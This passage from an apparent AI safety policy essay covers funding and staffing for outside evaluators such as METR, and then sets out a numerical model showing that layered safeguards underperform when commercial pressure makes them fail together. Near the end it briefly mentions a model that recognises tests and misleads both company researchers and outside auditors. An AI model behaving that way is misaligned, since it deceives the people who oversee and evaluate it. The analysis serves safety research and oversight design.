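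A workforce that cares about safety isn't enough either. The Morton Thiokol engineers who warned about Challenger lost the argument, and Leike's team at OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power. The most useful version of culture first therefore focuses less on attitudes than on who has the authority to stop a test or a launch and whether using it would end their career.

### Money and staff

METR's funding is the best-documented recent funding for outside assessment. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, far more than it had been asking for. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, so the commitments would pay for roughly 14 such lines of work for a year.

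METR has had more trouble finding people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person organisation. By September it had around 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money. Its new commitments amount to about $2 million per employee.

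METR relies mainly on donations for funding and doesn't accept them from employees of the leading AI companies. It has taken no money from the companies themselves, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. This arrangement protects its independence better than charging them a fee would, though a company could still make its work harder by withdrawing access.

Technical research has more people, but the figures are rough. By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 did non-technical safety work, up from 100. These groups don't match the three approaches exactly, because the technical group includes people who design tests for audits, and the non-technical group includes policy researchers as well as auditors.

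*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, is smaller, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its funding at over $10 million. Several of the fund's grants pay for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so they support both research and auditing.

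Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing fast. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. For 2026, Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 to $40 million. These totals don't separate research from other work. Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support METR, so auditors and researchers partly depend on the same donors.

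There is no comparable figure for internal norms. A company may employ people to write its safety policy, but most of the cost of following the policy comes from delayed launches and cancelled tests, which don't appear in any safety budget. A charity can't fund internal norms the way it can fund research or an audit, because they depend on a company's managers being willing to accept bad news.

These sums don't show which approach would gain most from another million dollars. Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that extra money for auditors may achieve little in the short term, or may attract people who would otherwise have done safety research. Training more people could help both fields, but it takes longer than raising money.

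### Three layers that fail together

Bengio and colleagues write that preventing certain harms may require "defence-in-depth", which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. A simple model shows how much this can help and when it doesn't.

Suppose a dangerous fault must get past three layers before it hurts anyone. A technical safeguard may block it, an auditor may find it, or an employee may notice it and stop the launch. Suppose also that each layer misses 20 per cent of faults. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 per cent of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

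The layers may not be independent, though. The share of faults that gets past all three could range from zero, if they miss entirely different faults, to 20 per cent, if they miss exactly the same ones. In the second case, the second and third layers would add nothing.

Commercial pressure is one plausible reason for layers to fail together. A company in a hurry may leave a safeguard unfinished, give its auditor too little time, and ignore an engineer who objects. Suppose this pressure defeats all three layers in 10 per cent of cases, while each layer still misses 20 per cent of faults overall. Half of each layer's misses come from the pressure. The other half fall in the remaining 90 per cent of cases, where each layer independently misses one fault in nine. The share of faults that gets past all three layers is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^3, or about 10.1 per cent.

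Anyone who tested the layers separately would still find that each misses 20 per cent. If they multiplied the three rates, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly 13.

| Situation | Faults that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 0.8% |
| Pressure defeats all three in 10% of cases | 10.1% |
| Same pressure, but one layer is perfect whenever the pressure is absent | 10.0% |
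| Pressure defeats all three in only 5% of cases | 5.1% |
| Pressure in 10% of cases, but one layer resists it and always misses 20% | 2.2% |
| Pressure in 10% of cases, but one layer resists it and always misses 50% | 5.6% |

Perfecting one layer achieves almost nothing here, because it fails along with the others under pressure, and those cases cause nearly all the harm. Halving how often the pressure wins roughly halves the total. (This assumes that the layers work as well as before in the other cases.)

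The last two rows show that a layer's resistance to pressure can matter more than its skill. An auditor who misses half of all faults but can't be pressured leaves 5.6 per cent of faults undetected by any layer. An auditor who is flawless until the company applies pressure leaves 10 per cent. In this example, it would be worth accepting a much less skilled auditor to get one who doesn't depend on the company.

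Safeguards can also fail together for reasons other than commercial pressure. A model that recognises tests can mislead the company's own researchers and an outside auditor in the same way. The International AI Safety Report's example of defence-in-depth combines a safety-trained model, filters on requests and answers, and content monitors, all of which may run on one company's systems. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single software setting switched off both the biological filters and the records that would have shown they were off.

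The failures in the Hugging Face attack may also have shared a cause. OpenAI turned off its cyber classifiers because of the hacking test, and staff may have played down the June alert for the same reason. If so, a better classifier would have made no difference, because OpenAI would have turned it off too.

The model is much simpler than a real company. Pressure usually weakens safeguards without completely defeating them all, and the layers can strengthen one another, as when researchers give auditors a better test. The 10 per cent is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.

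Investigators could estimate how often the layers fail together from good incident records. If the layers were independent, a second layer would miss 20 per cent of the faults that got past the first. In the example with pressure in 10 per cent of cases, it would miss about 56 per cent. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know about the faults that a later layer caught as well as those that caused harm. Companies would therefore have to report near misses, and say which safeguards had already failed and why.
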